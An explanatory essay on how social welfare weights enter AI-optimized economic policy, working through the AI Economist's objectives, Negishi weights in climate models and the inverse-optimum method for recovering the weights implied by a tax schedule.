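# The hidden social welfare weights in AI-optimized economic policy

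## What welfare weights are and how they enter an automated policy

Almost every economic policy leaves some people with more money and others with less, so judging which policy is better requires weighing the gains against the losses. Economists do this with social welfare weights, which are numbers that set how much a dollar for one person counts compared with a dollar for another. The idea goes back to at least the 1950s. More recently, researchers have built programs that search for the best tax schedule, benefit rule or market design, and these programs also need weights, whether or not anyone writes them down.

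Suppose a policy takes one dollar from a person who lives on $80,000 a year and gives it to a person who lives on $20,000. Total income stays the same, so whether the policy is an improvement depends on whether the dollar is worth more to society once the poorer person has it. A welfare weight is the social value a policy places on one more dollar for a given person, relative to the average person. Saez and Stantcheva (2013) point out in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* that only the ratios between weights matter. Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change how policies rank, so economists usually scale the weights to average one. If the poorer person's weight is 1.6 and the richer person's is 0.4, the dollar is worth four times as much after the transfer, and the policy would be worthwhile as long as more than 25 cents of the dollar reached the poorer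 person.

For a whole population, an analyst does the same arithmetic, multiplying each person's gain or loss in dollars by that person's weight and adding up the results. A positive total means an improvement. This works only for small changes, because a large transfer changes how well off people are and therefore their weights.

### The two parts of a weight

A welfare weight is the product of two quantities that the literature has often run together:

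weight of person i ∝ (social value of a bit more well-being for i) × (well-being that i gets from one more dollar)

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights*, Adler (2013) calls the left-hand factor the marginal moral value of utility and the right-hand factor the marginal utility of money, where "utility" means well-being on a numerical scale. The right-hand factor alone reflects the fact that a dollar makes much less difference to a billionaire than to someone on an ordinary income. The left-hand factor reflects a separate moral judgement, such as the view that an equal improvement in well-being matters more when it goes to a person whose life is going badly.

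Economists usually estimate the right-hand factor from how people choose between gambles over money. In the most common version, a dollar's effect on well-being is proportional to c^(−λ), where c is the money the person has to spend and λ measures how strongly people dislike risk. With λ = 1, the dollar does four times as much for the person on $20,000 as for the person on $80,000. With λ = 2, it does sixteen times as much. This half of the weight is only partly a matter of fact, because any weight depends on an assumption about how to compare well-being across people. Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, imagine two people with the same income, the same preferences and the same willingness to pay for a fishing trip, one of whom enjoys it more. Data on their choices would not reveal the difference.

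Acland and Greenberg nevertheless want analysts to apply the factor for the value of money ("utility-weights") and to leave the moral factor ("equity-weights") to elected decision makers. They argue that when a score combines both, a reader can't tell whether it rose because total well-being increased, because well-being became more equal, or both. Similarly, someone who audits a program and finds a weight of 1.6 can't tell from the number alone whether it came from an estimate of λ or from somebody's view about fairness.

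### Social welfare functions

A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's outcomes into one number that a policymaker tries to raise. The function determines each person's welfare weight, which is how much that number rises when that person gets another dollar. Three functions are common. In each, u₁ to uₙ stand for the well-being of the n people in the population.

The utilitarian function adds up well-being:

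W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

It favours the poor only because a dollar does more for them. It has no preference about how well-being itself is spread.

A function that gives priority to the worse off (economists also call this one isoelastic, or Atkinson) shrinks high levels of well-being before adding them up:

W = [u₁^(1−γ) + u₂^(1−γ) + … + uₙ^(1−γ)] / (1−γ), with γ > 0

When γ equals 1, the formula becomes the sum of the logarithms of well-being. A larger γ gives more priority to the worse off. The parameter γ is a moral choice, while λ describes people's own attitude to risk, but the two are easy to confuse because their formulas have the same shape.

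Maximin looks only at whoever is worst off:

W = the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

These rules can give different results, as one of Adler's examples shows. A policy raises Jim's well-being from 10 to 11 and lowers Sue's from 30 to 25. It fails under the utilitarian function because total well-being falls by four. It passes under maximin because Jim, who is the worst off, gains. Under the priority function, it fails for low values of γ and passes for high ones, with the switch between 1.6 and 1.7.

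For the two people on $20,000 and $80,000, the weights come out as follows if well-being is the logarithm of income, with its zero at $10,000 a year:

| Rule | Weight at $20,000 | Weight at $80,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add up dollars | 1 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Priority to the worse off, γ = 1 | 1.85 | 0.15 |
| Maximin | 2 | 0 |

The choice of zero point makes no real difference in the utilitarian row, but it matters in the priority row. With the zero at $10,000, a dollar counts twelve times as much for the poorer person as for the richer one. With the zero at $1,000, it counts just under six times as much. A programmer could make that change while tidying up the code, without thinking of it as a decision about anybody's welfare.

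Saez and Stantcheva propose skipping the function and writing down the weights directly. Their weights can depend on things that don't enter anyone's well-being, such as how much tax a person already pays or whether the person grew up poor, so they can reflect ideas of fairness that the three functions leave out. But Sher (2021) proves in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* that unless the weights have an essentially utilitarian structure, they rank some tax policies in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. A program that follows such weights from one small reform to the next could therefore search forever.

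### Adding up dollars is a choice of equal weights

Conventional cost-benefit analysis adds up what people would pay for a policy, subtracts what others would accept as compensation for it, and approves the policy if the total is positive. This gives everyone a weight of one, though people often describe it as leaving weights out. In Acland and Greenberg's example, a policy brings a corporate attorney $100 and costs a custodial worker $90. With equal weights, the total is plus $10. If a dollar counts even 12% more for the custodian, the total is negative.

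Equal weights on dollars also imply unequal weights on well-being. If a dollar adds four times as much to the well-being of the person on $20,000, the two people's dollars count equally only if a unit of the richer person's well-being counts four times as much, which few people would openly defend.

One defence of the unweighted sum is that a positive total is meant to show only that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, not that welfare has risen. This reading is coherent, but the compensation is hypothetical, and the custodian still loses $90. Another defence is that the tax system should handle distribution so that other policies can focus on increasing the total. This seems more reasonable for a road-building program, for example, but it doesn't help when the program under audit is designing the tax system.

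### How a policy optimizer works

A policy optimizer is a program that searches for the policy that scores highest on a given objective. Its builder must supply the objective, a model of the economy, a set of permitted policies and a search method.

The weights officially enter through the objective, which may be one of the functions above or a stand-in such as revenue. The model of the economy predicts what people will do under each policy, for example how much less they will work if taxes rise. If the model leaves out a response such as moving abroad, the optimizer will underestimate the cost of some transfers. The permitted policies limit which weights can have any effect. A tax schedule that depends only on income has to treat a healthy person and a disabled person with the same income alike, however different their weights, so Saez and Stantcheva average the weights at each income level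 before putting them into a tax formula.

The search method can be as simple as trying every option. For complicated economies researchers have turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. In two-level reinforcement learning, simulated people adapt to the policy while the planner, the part of the optimizer that plays the government, adapts to them. A round of training for a tax planner goes roughly like this:

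1. The planner sets the tax rates for the coming year.
2. The simulated people decide how much to work and what to trade. Each one's reward is the change in their own well-being, after tax and effort.
3. The program collects the taxes and pays the money back out. The planner's reward is the change in the social welfare function.
4. Both sides adjust their behaviour in the light of their rewards, and the round starts again.

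Training the planner and the simulated workers together is hard because each change in tax rates changes the workers' best choices, and those choices change which tax rates are best. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, found that their planner failed to improve if it started learning too early, so they first let the workers practise under random taxes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a simpler design in which only the planner learns and the rest of the economy is a fixed model.

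In both designs the planner takes its reward as given. More training brings the policy closer to maximising that reward, but no step in the process checks whether anyone would endorse how it weights different people's welfare. Rawat comments that the welfare ranking in the AI Economist's results depends on the choice of social welfare function and on people having no responses beyond those in the simulation.

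Much of this work belongs to mechanism design, a branch of economics. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's actions or reports into allocations and payments. In a sealed-bid auction, the rules turn bids into a winner and a price. A tax schedule is also a mechanism. It turns the income people choose to earn into a payment, and it has to work even though the government can't observe how much they could have earned. The designer looks for rules that lead to a good outcome when everyone acts in their own interest. *Social Environment Design* (2024) describes automated mechanism design as using an algorithm to search for such rules, and mentions neural networks that learn the allocation and payment rules of auctions. The definition of a good outcome still has to come from outside the algorithm.

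### Three ways weights become hidden

Weights can go unnoticed because they are unstated, mislabelled, or implied by a modelling choice made for another reason.

A system trained on votes can have welfare weights that nobody states. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) reports on a program that learned to redistribute money among the players of an investment game to win a majority vote among them. The researchers deliberately avoided building in their own values. But the resulting rule moves money from some players to others, so it has weights that appear nowhere in the program's objective.

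The AI Economist's "utilitarian" objective multiplies each simulated worker's utility by the inverse of that worker's income. The label is misleading because a standard utilitarian function weights everyone's utility equally.

The best-documented case of weights that follow from a technical choice comes from climate economics. Models that divide the world into regions and maximize total well-being tend to recommend enormous transfers from rich regions to poor ones, since a dollar does more good there. Modellers considered these transfers unrealistic and a distraction from climate policy, and many removed them with Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes the procedure. The modeller runs the model once without trade or transfers, calculates how much well-being a dollar adds in each region,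 and multiplies each region's well-being by the inverse of that number. A dollar then counts the same everywhere, so the model no longer recommends the transfers. But well-being in rich regions now counts for more than well-being in poor ones, just as it does when an analyst adds up unweighted dollars. Stanton writes that most users of these models don't know the weights are there.

Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, replaced the Negishi weights in a leading regional model with equal weights on everyone's well-being, while still ruling out transfers. This raised the best uniform carbon price for 2025 by about 15%. Much of the increase is due to Africa, which stands to lose most from climate change and which Negishi weights count least. When the model could set different prices in rich and poor regions, cumulative emissions were 21% lower. Lang also shows that the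 effect could go the other way if damages and the costs of cutting emissions fell differently across countries, so the weights alone aren't enough to predict its direction.

Negishi weights have a legitimate use in helping to compute what competitive markets would do. A modeller can use them for such a forecast without claiming that rich people's welfare matters more. But if someone presents the result as the "optimal" policy, the weights become a moral judgment about whose welfare matters more, and nobody chose them for that purpose.

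An auditor therefore starts with the objective as coded, regardless of its label, and derives the weights from it. The auditor then works backwards from the policy itself, using tools such as the inverse-optimum method, which finds the weights under which an observed policy would be the best available one. If the recovered weights pass tests of reliability, the auditor compares them with the weights of existing governments and asks whether anyone can defend them. The last step is to publish the weights so that the people affected can object.

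## Deriving the weights from the objective the system was given

If an auditor can see a system's objective, the welfare weights follow from it by calculus, in three steps:

1. Write the objective, as coded, as a function of how much money each person has.
2. For each person, work out how much the objective rises when that person gets one more dollar and nobody else's money changes. This is the derivative of the objective with respect to that person's income.
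3. Divide each derivative by the average of all the derivatives, so that the weights average one.

Step 2 holds behaviour fixed. A dollar of tax relief might lead someone to work more, but the economic model handles that prediction, and including it here would give a number that reflects both values and incentives. If a formula is too tangled to differentiate by hand, the auditor can add a dollar to one person's income, run the scoring code again and record the change in the score. Taking a dollar away is also useful, because some objectives count a loss differently from a gain.

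The AI Economist is a good system to practise on because its designers published their formulas and trained the planner on two different objectives in the same economy.

### The simulated economy and its planner

The AI Economist sets taxes in a small game-like economy called Gather-Trade-Build. Four or ten simulated workers move around a grid and collect wood and stone. They can sell these materials to each other, or use one unit of each to build a house, which pays between 10 and 30 coins depending on the worker's skill. Every action takes effort. Zheng and colleagues charge a worker 0.21 units of labour for moving or gathering, 0.05 for trading and 2.1 for building. A worker's well-being is

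u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) − L

where C is the worker's coins after tax, L is the labour the worker has done so far, and η, like λ in the earlier examples, sets how quickly an extra coin loses value. Workers start with no coins, so C is also their total after-tax income up to that point. With η = 0.23, the value the designers chose, the curve is quite flat. A coin adds only 1.4 times as much to the well-being of a worker with 20 coins as it does for a worker with 80.

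A run lasts 1,000 time steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year the planner picks a marginal rate, meaning the tax on the next coin earned, for each of seven income brackets. Rates run from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. The brackets copy those of the 2018 US federal income tax, with one coin standing for $1,000. At the end of the year the program collects the taxes and divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner can see market prices and each worker's income and belongings, but not their skill.

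The workers train for 50 million steps without taxes and then for another billion with them, while a cap on the tax rates gradually rises from 10% to 100%. Low-skilled workers learn to specialise in gathering and selling materials, and high-skilled workers learn to buy the materials and build. High earners learn to bunch their income into certain years so that more of it falls into brackets with low rates.

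Zheng and colleagues compare the planner with three baselines. One has no taxes, and one uses rates adapted from the 2018 US federal schedule. The third uses a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that calculates the best tax rates for a simpler economy. Its inputs are the distribution of incomes, a set of welfare weights, and the elasticity of taxable income, which measures how strongly reported income responds when people keep more of each extra dollar.

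### Equality times productivity

One of the two objectives multiplies a measure of equality by the total number of coins, which the designers call productivity. The equality measure uses the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that compares the income gaps between people with total income. For N workers, let S be their total coins and let D be the sum of the absolute gaps |Cᵢ − Cⱼ| over all ordered pairs, so that each pair of workers counts twice. Then

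Gini = D / (2N × S)

equality = 1 − [N/(N−1)] × Gini = 1 − D / (2(N−1) × S)

Multiplying equality by S cancels the S in the denominator:

equality × productivity = S − D / (2(N−1))

So the objective is total income minus a penalty for income gaps. This form is much easier to differentiate than the product.

Suppose the worker ranked r from the poorest gets one more coin. The total rises by one. The worker's gap to each of the r − 1 poorer workers grows by one coin, and the gap to each of the N − r richer workers shrinks by one. Each gap appears twice in D, so D changes by 2(2r − N − 1), and the score changes by

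1 − (2r − N − 1)/(N − 1) = 2(N − r)/(N − 1)

These numbers already average one, so they are the welfare weights. For four workers, from poorest to richest, they are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0.

For example, if four workers earn 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins, the total is 200. The six gaps between pairs add up to 400, so D is 800 and the penalty is 800/6, or 133.3, which leaves a score of 66.7. If the richest worker gains a coin, the total rises to 201, but three gaps grow by one coin each, so the penalty rises to 134.3 and the score is still 66.7. If the poorest worker gains the coin instead, the score rises to 68.7.

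An extra coin for the richest worker therefore adds nothing to the planner's score. That worker affects the score only by paying tax and by buying wood and stone from the others. Tax revenue is split equally, so each coin of it adds the average weight, which is one, to the score. If behaviour didn't change, taking a coin from anyone with a weight below one would therefore raise the score. With four workers, those are the two richest. The planner doesn't take everything they earn because they would then stop working.

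The richest worker's weight is zero because of the factor N/(N−1). The ordinary Gini index for four people can reach only 3/4, so the factor rescales it to make equality run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. Without the factor, the four weights would be 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25, and a coin for the richest worker would still add to the score. In a country of millions the factor makes no practical difference, but in an economy of four it removes the richest worker's gains from the score altogether.

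The objective is close to one Amartya Sen proposed in the 1970s, which judges a country's income by its average multiplied by one minus the Gini index. Sen's measure is the AI Economist's score per person without the correction factor. In a large population, a person's weight under either measure is twice the share of people who are richer. The person in the middle has a weight of 1, someone at the 10th percentile has 1.8, and someone at the 90th has 0.2.

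These weights depend only on the order of incomes. The person at the 10th percentile counts nine times as much as the person at the 90th, whether the second person earns 10% more or a hundred times more. This is defensible if someone's claim on society depends on how many others are better off, but harder to defend if weights should follow need, since need depends on what a person can afford. A person's weight also jumps when their rank changes. If all four workers have the same income, a coin gained by one adds nothing to the score, because it makes that worker the richest, while a coin lost lowers the score by two.

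Multiplying equality by productivity is one of a family of possible objectives, though it can look like a neutral compromise between two goals. David Donaldson and John Weymark later generalised the Gini index with a parameter, ν, that sets how much priority the poor receive. In a large population, someone richer than a share p of the others has weight ν(1−p)^(ν−1). Setting ν to 1 adds up dollars regardless of who receives them, 2 gives the weights above, and very large values approach maximin. With ν = 3, the person at the 10th percentile counts 81 times as much as the person at the 90th, compared with nine times when ν = 2. The AI Economist fixes ν at 2 by using the product, but does not mention that this is a choice.

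### Effort and time in the same objective

Labour lowers the workers' well-being, but this objective leaves it out. Two economies with the same coins get the same score even if people in one of them work twice as hard. Consider a worker who has 1,000 coins and would earn the minimum of 10 coins for building a house. The extra coins would add about 2.04 to this worker's well-being and the labour would subtract 2.1, so the house isn't worth building even with free materials and no tax. But if this is the poorest of four workers, the house would add 20 to the planner's score, so a tax change that pushed the worker into building it would count as an improvement. The weights derived above therefore apply to coins, and the corresponding weight on an hour of rest is zero for everyone.

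The training procedure adds a second set of weights by discounting the planner's later rewards by a factor of 0.998 per step. The discount compounds, so if the workers' ranks stay the same, a coin that someone receives at the end of the first tax year counts about six times as much as a coin at the end of the tenth. Zheng and colleagues explain that a discount has practical benefits for training, and they didn't tune it any further. It rewards the planner more for policies whose benefits come early, and an auditor who differentiated only the welfare formula would miss these weights.

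### The objective called utilitarian

The other objective adds up the workers' well-being after multiplying each worker's by a factor ω:

W = ω₁u₁ + ω₂u₂ + … + ω_N u_N, with ωᵢ proportional to 1/Cᵢ

The factors sum to one. The misleading "utilitarian" label dates from the 2022 version of the paper. In the 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues used "utilitarian" only for ω = 1 and listed inverse-income weighting as a separate option.

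The weights depend on whether the factors stay fixed while incomes change. Suppose first that the program calculates them once and holds them there. An extra coin raises a worker's well-being by C^(−η), and the factor multiplies this by 1/C, so the value of the coin is proportional to

C^(−(1+η))

With η = 0.23, a coin counts 5.5 times as much for a worker with 20 coins as for a worker with 80. Under a standard utilitarian function, it would count 1.4 times as much. Most of the priority for the poor comes from the factor ω, a moral judgement, rather than from the diminishing value of money.

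If the program recalculates the factors from current incomes, a worker who gets richer also gets a smaller ω. The smaller factor applies to all of that worker's well-being, not only to the part added by the extra income, so the score can fall. For example, with η set to 0.5 for easy arithmetic and labour ignored, two workers with incomes of 1 and 100 coins have well-being of 0 and 18. Their factors are 1/1.01 and 0.01/1.01, which gives a score of 0.178. If the richer worker's income rises to 121 coins while the poorer worker's stays the same, the richer worker's well-being rises to 20, but the smaller factor lowers the score to 0.164. The planner receives a negative reward even though one worker is better off and neither is worse off. With the original factors, the score would have risen to 0.198.

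The table compares the weights for the four incomes used earlier, with η = 0.23 and labour left out. The row for Saez's formula shows the weights the designers gave that baseline.

| Objective | 10 coins | 20 coins | 30 coins | 140 coins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add up coins | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard utilitarian | 1.26 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Equality times productivity | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
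| Inverse income, factors fixed | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Inverse income, factors recalculated | 3.06 | 0.68 | 0.27 | −0.001 |
| Saez's formula | 2.10 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

At these incomes, the richest worker's weight in the recalculated version is just below zero, and a somewhat higher income would make it more negative. The problem is worse if the factors don't sum to one, because the score is then a plain sum of u/C, and giving an extra coin to anyone who already has more than about seven lowers the score. Labour changes these numbers because the shrinking factor then applies to well-being net of effort. The reversal may disappear for a worker who has done a lot of work.

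The published formulas don't settle which version the planner trained on. In the 2020 paper, the factor is one over the worker's coins at time t, so it changes during the run. But that paper used the inverse-income objective only to compare results, and trained the planner on equality times productivity. The 2022 paper did train a planner on inverse-income weights, but its formula for the factor has no time index. Its main text also refers to income before tax, while its methods section uses accumulated coins, which reflect taxes and transfers.

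The second ambiguity is whether the factors depend on income before tax or on accumulated coins. If they depend on income, a transfer to a poor worker changes that worker's factor only if the worker changes behaviour. If they depend on coins, the transfer itself lowers the recipient's factor, and the tax that funds it raises the taxpayer's factor.

An auditor could resolve both points by reading the function that calculates the planner's reward in the released code, Salesforce's *Foundation + AI Economist*, and checking which income it uses and whether it recomputes the inverse at every step. Raising one worker's coins and running the function would reveal a negative weight within seconds. Salesforce, the software company where the designers worked, archived the code as a read-only repository in November 2023.

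### What the planner achieved

Zheng and colleagues first tested the planner in a simpler economy, where 100 workers each choose once how many hours to work. The planner's tax rates and welfare nearly matched those from Saez's formula, which is optimal there. Well-being in that economy rises linearly with after-tax income, so C^(−η) drops out and the weight on a coin is just inverse income. The planner and the formula therefore used the same weights, which makes this a fair test of the search method.

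In Gather-Trade-Build with four workers, the planner beat Saez's formula by more than 8% on the inverse-income objective and by more than 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The 2020 version reported a 16% gain on equality times productivity with four workers. In that version, equality was 47% higher and productivity 11% lower under the planner's taxes than with no taxes.

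These percentages don't all mean the same thing. Equality times productivity is measured in coins, and it doubles if everyone's income doubles. Under this objective, a 12% gain is therefore as good as raising every worker's income by 12%. The 8% gain can't be read this way, because its size depends on where the well-being scale has its zero. Adding a constant to everyone's well-being would change the percentage without changing which policy is better.

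The comparison on equality times productivity also isn't quite like for like, because Saez's formula isn't explicitly designed for this objective, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. They gave the formula inverse-income weights and found that these tended to improve the product anyway. In the later version, they also tuned its elasticity separately for each objective to get the best result from it. Inverse income and rank give fairly similar weights for the four incomes in the table, so the mismatch seems modest. Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the gap to trade between workers, which the formula leaves out. This seems plausible, but some of the 12% could still come from the planner using weights that match the objective.

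The ranking of the baselines changed with the objective. Saez's formula always did better than the US federal schedule on the inverse-income objective, but the federal schedule often did better on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. Similarly, in the 2020 version's experiments with human participants, the AI-designed tax did about as well as Saez's formula on equality times productivity but better on inverse-income welfare.

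The planner's marginal tax rates went up and down as income rose, whereas US federal rates rise with income and the rates from Saez's formula mostly fell with income in this economy. With four workers, the planner set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and its lowest on the neighbouring brackets, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. Under its schedule, transfers from the most skilled worker to the others were 46% larger than under the baselines, and equality was at least 9% higher.

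A planner can set low rates between 160 and 510 coins even if it gives high earners no weight. This planner's objective gives the richest worker's coins a weight of zero, or close to it if the inverse-income factors are fixed. The low rates seem to be explained by their effect on other people. When the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the most skilled worker bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, though neither was near that bracket.

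The schedules for the two objectives looked alike with four workers but differed with ten, where overall rates were lower for equality times productivity. Zheng and colleagues concede that the economy is too complex for them to explain the schedules intuitively.

They also write that the simulation's conclusions aren't meant for real policy. It has very few workers, isn't grounded in real-world data and lacks the range of choices that real people face. They warn that someone could manipulate a larger future version to increase inequality and then use the AI to deflect responsibility, and that a simulation that leaves out parts of the population could produce biased recommendations. They ask anyone who builds policy on such simulations to make the code open to inspection.

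Salesforce was more hopeful in its announcement, which presented the open-source release as a way to "reduce ideological bias" and to focus debate on the choice of policy goals. Focusing debate on goals is realistic, and a table of weights would help. The claim about bias is harder to accept. Simulation can settle disagreements about how people respond to a tax, but the formula already gave the richest worker's coins a weight of zero before the first run.

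### Later systems with the same objective

Researchers have since made the simulation faster and the planners more capable, and several have kept the original objective. *EconoJax* (2024), a rebuilt version, trains 100 simulated workers in about 13 minutes, compared with days for the original. Its government also sets taxes to maximise equality while preserving productivity. *Simulating the Effect of Universal Basic Income* uses the same formula as the original, equality times productivity, to study basic income.

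Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, built a planner that infers workers' hidden traits, such as skill, from their behavior and uses them to predict responses to a policy. In the AI Economist's four-worker economy, it matched the productivity of a standard reinforcement-learning planner and achieved much higher equality. They define social welfare in general as the sum of everyone's rewards, which for these workers would mean a standard utilitarian function. But in the tax experiment they measure it as equality times productivity, which leaves out the disutility of effort. For the four incomes in the table, this change raises the poorest worker's weight from 1.26 to 2 and lowers the richest worker's from 0.69 to 0. The paper calls both measures social welfare, so a reader who applied the general definition to the tax results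 would get the wrong weights.

Critics of the AI Economist within this field have mostly objected to its lack of realism. *EconGym* (2025), a collection of simulated economies for testing AI planners, faults earlier platforms for simplified scenarios, a narrow range of tasks and studying one economic issue at a time. It cites the AI Economist's simulated economy of wood and stone as an example of one too far from the real world for its policies to transfer. A more realistic simulation would improve the predictions, but the same objective would still give the richest person's dollars a weight of zero.

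Some newer results use a different measure. Rawat describes a 2025 tax planner by Mi and colleagues that handles 1,000 simulated households, and reports that it achieved four times the GDP per person of Saez's formula. Comparing GDP gives every dollar a weight of one. A planner could therefore score higher by cutting redistribution that a Saez-type formula, with higher weights on the poor, would include despite the loss of GDP.

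## Recovering the weights from a tax schedule

Sometimes an auditor can't see the objective, because a government might publish the tax schedule its software recommended but not the code, or a contractor might treat the scoring rule as a trade secret. The inverse-optimum method requires only the schedule, the distribution of incomes and an estimate of how people respond to taxes. It assumes that the schedule is the best available one under some set of welfare weights and solves for those weights.

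The idea of recovering welfare weights from existing policy is older than its use on income taxes. *Political Preferences for Redistribution in Sweden* (Bastani and Lundberg, 2016) traces it to work on cost-benefit analysis in the 1960s and mentions a 1978 study that recovered the weights implied by Norway's taxes on goods. Bourguignon and Spadaro (2005), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, were the first to try it on an income tax, as far as they knew. The weights can also be easier to find than the best tax schedule. *Inverse Optimal Taxation in Closed Form* (Tsujiyama and Heathcote, 2017) shows that an exact formula for the weights sometimes exists even when nobody can solve for the best schedule directly.

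### Raising the top rate by one point

Suppose a schedule has a top rate of 40% on income above $500,000, and the people in this bracket earn $1.5 million on average. If the government raises the rate to 41%, the effects for the average person in the bracket are as follows:

1. The higher rate applies to $1 million of income, so the person would pay $10,000 more if nobody changed their behaviour.
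2. This loss lowers social welfare by $10,000 times the person's welfare weight.
3. The person now keeps 59 cents of an extra dollar instead of 60, which is 1.67% less. If the elasticity of taxable income is 0.5, reported income falls by half that percentage, or $12,500. The government loses 40% of this, or $5,000.

The government ends up with $5,000. If it divides the money equally among the population, each dollar counts at the average weight, which is one, so the gain in welfare is $5,000. In Saez and Stantcheva's definition, a tax system is optimal if no small reform that balances the budget can raise the weighted sum of gains and losses. So if 40% is the best rate, the $5,000 gain must equal the $10,000 loss multiplied by the weight, which means the weight is 0.5.

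The $12,500 of lost income doesn't count as a further loss of welfare. Before the reform, the person had chosen how much to work, so the last dollar earned was only just worth the effort. Giving up that dollar leaves the person almost as well off, though the government loses tax revenue.

### The general formula

The same argument works at any income z. Let T′ be the marginal tax rate at z, F(z) the share of people who earn less than z, and f(z) the density of people at z, which measures how many earn about that much. Now raise the marginal rate over a narrow band of incomes just above z, so that everyone above the band pays one dollar more. Per head of population, the effects are:

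- revenue gained: 1 − F(z), which is one dollar from each person above z
- welfare lost: [1 − F(z)] × G(z), where G(z) is the average weight of the people above z
- revenue lost through behaviour: z f(z) × e(z) × T′/(1 − T′), where e(z) is the elasticity of taxable income at z

Only people inside the band face a higher marginal rate, so only they earn less. At the best rate, the revenue gained minus the revenue lost equals the welfare lost. Dividing by 1 − F(z) gives

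G(z) = 1 − a(z) × e(z) × T′/(1 − T′), with a(z) = z f(z)/[1 − F(z)]

The term a(z) compares the income inside the band, which shrinks when the rate rises, with the number of people above it, who pay the extra dollar. Top incomes often follow a Pareto distribution, for which a(z) is the same at every z and equals m/(m − z), where m is the average income above z. In the example, a(z) is 1.5/(1.5 − 0.5) = 1.5. Solving the formula for T′ instead of G(z) gives the Saez tax formula that Zheng and colleagues used as a baseline.

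G(z) is an average over everyone above z. To find the weight at z itself, written g(z), the auditor looks at how the group's total weight changes as z rises and people drop out of it:

g(z) = −[1/f(z)] × d/dz {[1 − F(z)] × G(z)}

Where the tax rate and the elasticity are constant, this becomes

g(z) = 1 − e × T′/(1 − T′) × k(z), with k(z) = −[1 + z f′(z)/f(z)]

Here f′(z) is the slope of the density, so k(z) measures how quickly the number of people falls as income rises. In a Pareto distribution, k(z) equals a(z), so the weight at z equals the average weight above it.

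*Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) interprets this number as the cost to the government of a tax cut worth one dollar to people who earn about z. If nobody changed their behaviour, the cost would be one dollar. But some people who earn slightly less will work more to qualify, which raises revenue, and some who earn slightly more will work less, which lowers it. The net effect on revenue depends on the shape of the income distribution. In the United States, Hendren estimates that k(z) rises from about −1 at the bottom to about 2 at the top and crosses zero near the 60th percentile.

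A flat tax doesn't imply equal weights. With Hendren's figures for k(z), a flat rate of 30% and an elasticity of 0.25 imply a weight of 1.11 at the bottom and 0.79 at the top. Equal weights would imply a marginal rate of zero at every income, since there would be no reason to redistribute.

The weight at z is also harder to estimate than the average weight above z, because it depends on the slopes of the income density and the tax rates. Small errors in the data can change the estimated slopes a lot. Bourguignon and Spadaro therefore based most of their conclusions on the average, and warned against reading much into the top two or three percentiles, where they had few observations.

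### How much depends on the elasticity

The table repeats the top-rate example with different elasticities. The last column shows the revenue-maximizing top rate, 1/(1 + a × e).

| Elasticity | Revenue left from the $10,000 | Implied weight | Revenue-maximizing rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | $7,500 | 0.75 | 73% |
| 0.5 | $5,000 | 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.87 | $1,300 | 0.13 | 43% |
| 1 | $0 | 0 | 40% |
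| 1.2 | −$2,000 | −0.2 | 36% |
| 3 | −$20,000 | −2 | 18% |

The schedule is the same in every row, but the implied weight on a dollar for top earners falls from three quarters of the average at an elasticity of 0.25 to zero at an elasticity of 1. Both elasticities are within the range of 0 to 1 where Bourguignon and Spadaro found most published estimates of how labour supply responds to pay. They ran their own calculations with both 0.1 and 0.5. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a low enough elasticity makes any schedule consistent with positive weights, so a designer can defend almost any tax rate by assuming that people hardly respond to it.

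The right elasticity depends on what the auditor wants to know. Bastani and Lundberg wanted to know what Swedish politicians valued, so they needed the elasticity that politicians believed in. They searched government reports and found figures close to the 0.2 they were using. For a policy optimizer, the equivalent is the elasticity of the simulated people, since the optimizer had only their responses to work from. A real-world elasticity instead gives the weights that would justify the schedule if a government adopted it. If simulated people have an elasticity of 0.25 and real ones have 0.5, an optimizer might choose a 40% top rate with a weight of 0.75 on top earners, but a government would need a weight of 0.5 to defend the same rate. It seems best to report both sets of weights.

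### What a negative weight means

With an elasticity of 1.2, raising the top rate to 41% loses $2,000 in revenue for each person in the bracket, so cutting the rate slightly would raise revenue. Top earners would be better off, and the government could share the extra money among everyone else. The schedule is inefficient whatever weights one prefers, unless one objects to a rich person's gain in itself, perhaps because one thinks inequality is harmful even when nobody loses money.

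Bergstrom and Dodds (2026), in *A general theory of inverse welfare functions*, prove for a wide range of tax systems that if the average weight is negative over some range of incomes, a reform can help some people and hurt nobody. They also show that no small reform can do this if all the weights are positive.

A negative weight has at least three possible explanations. The optimizer may have stopped before it found the best schedule. The auditor may have assumed too high an elasticity. Or the objective may really count some people's gains as losses, as the AI Economist's inverse-income objective can if the program recalculates its factors during the run.

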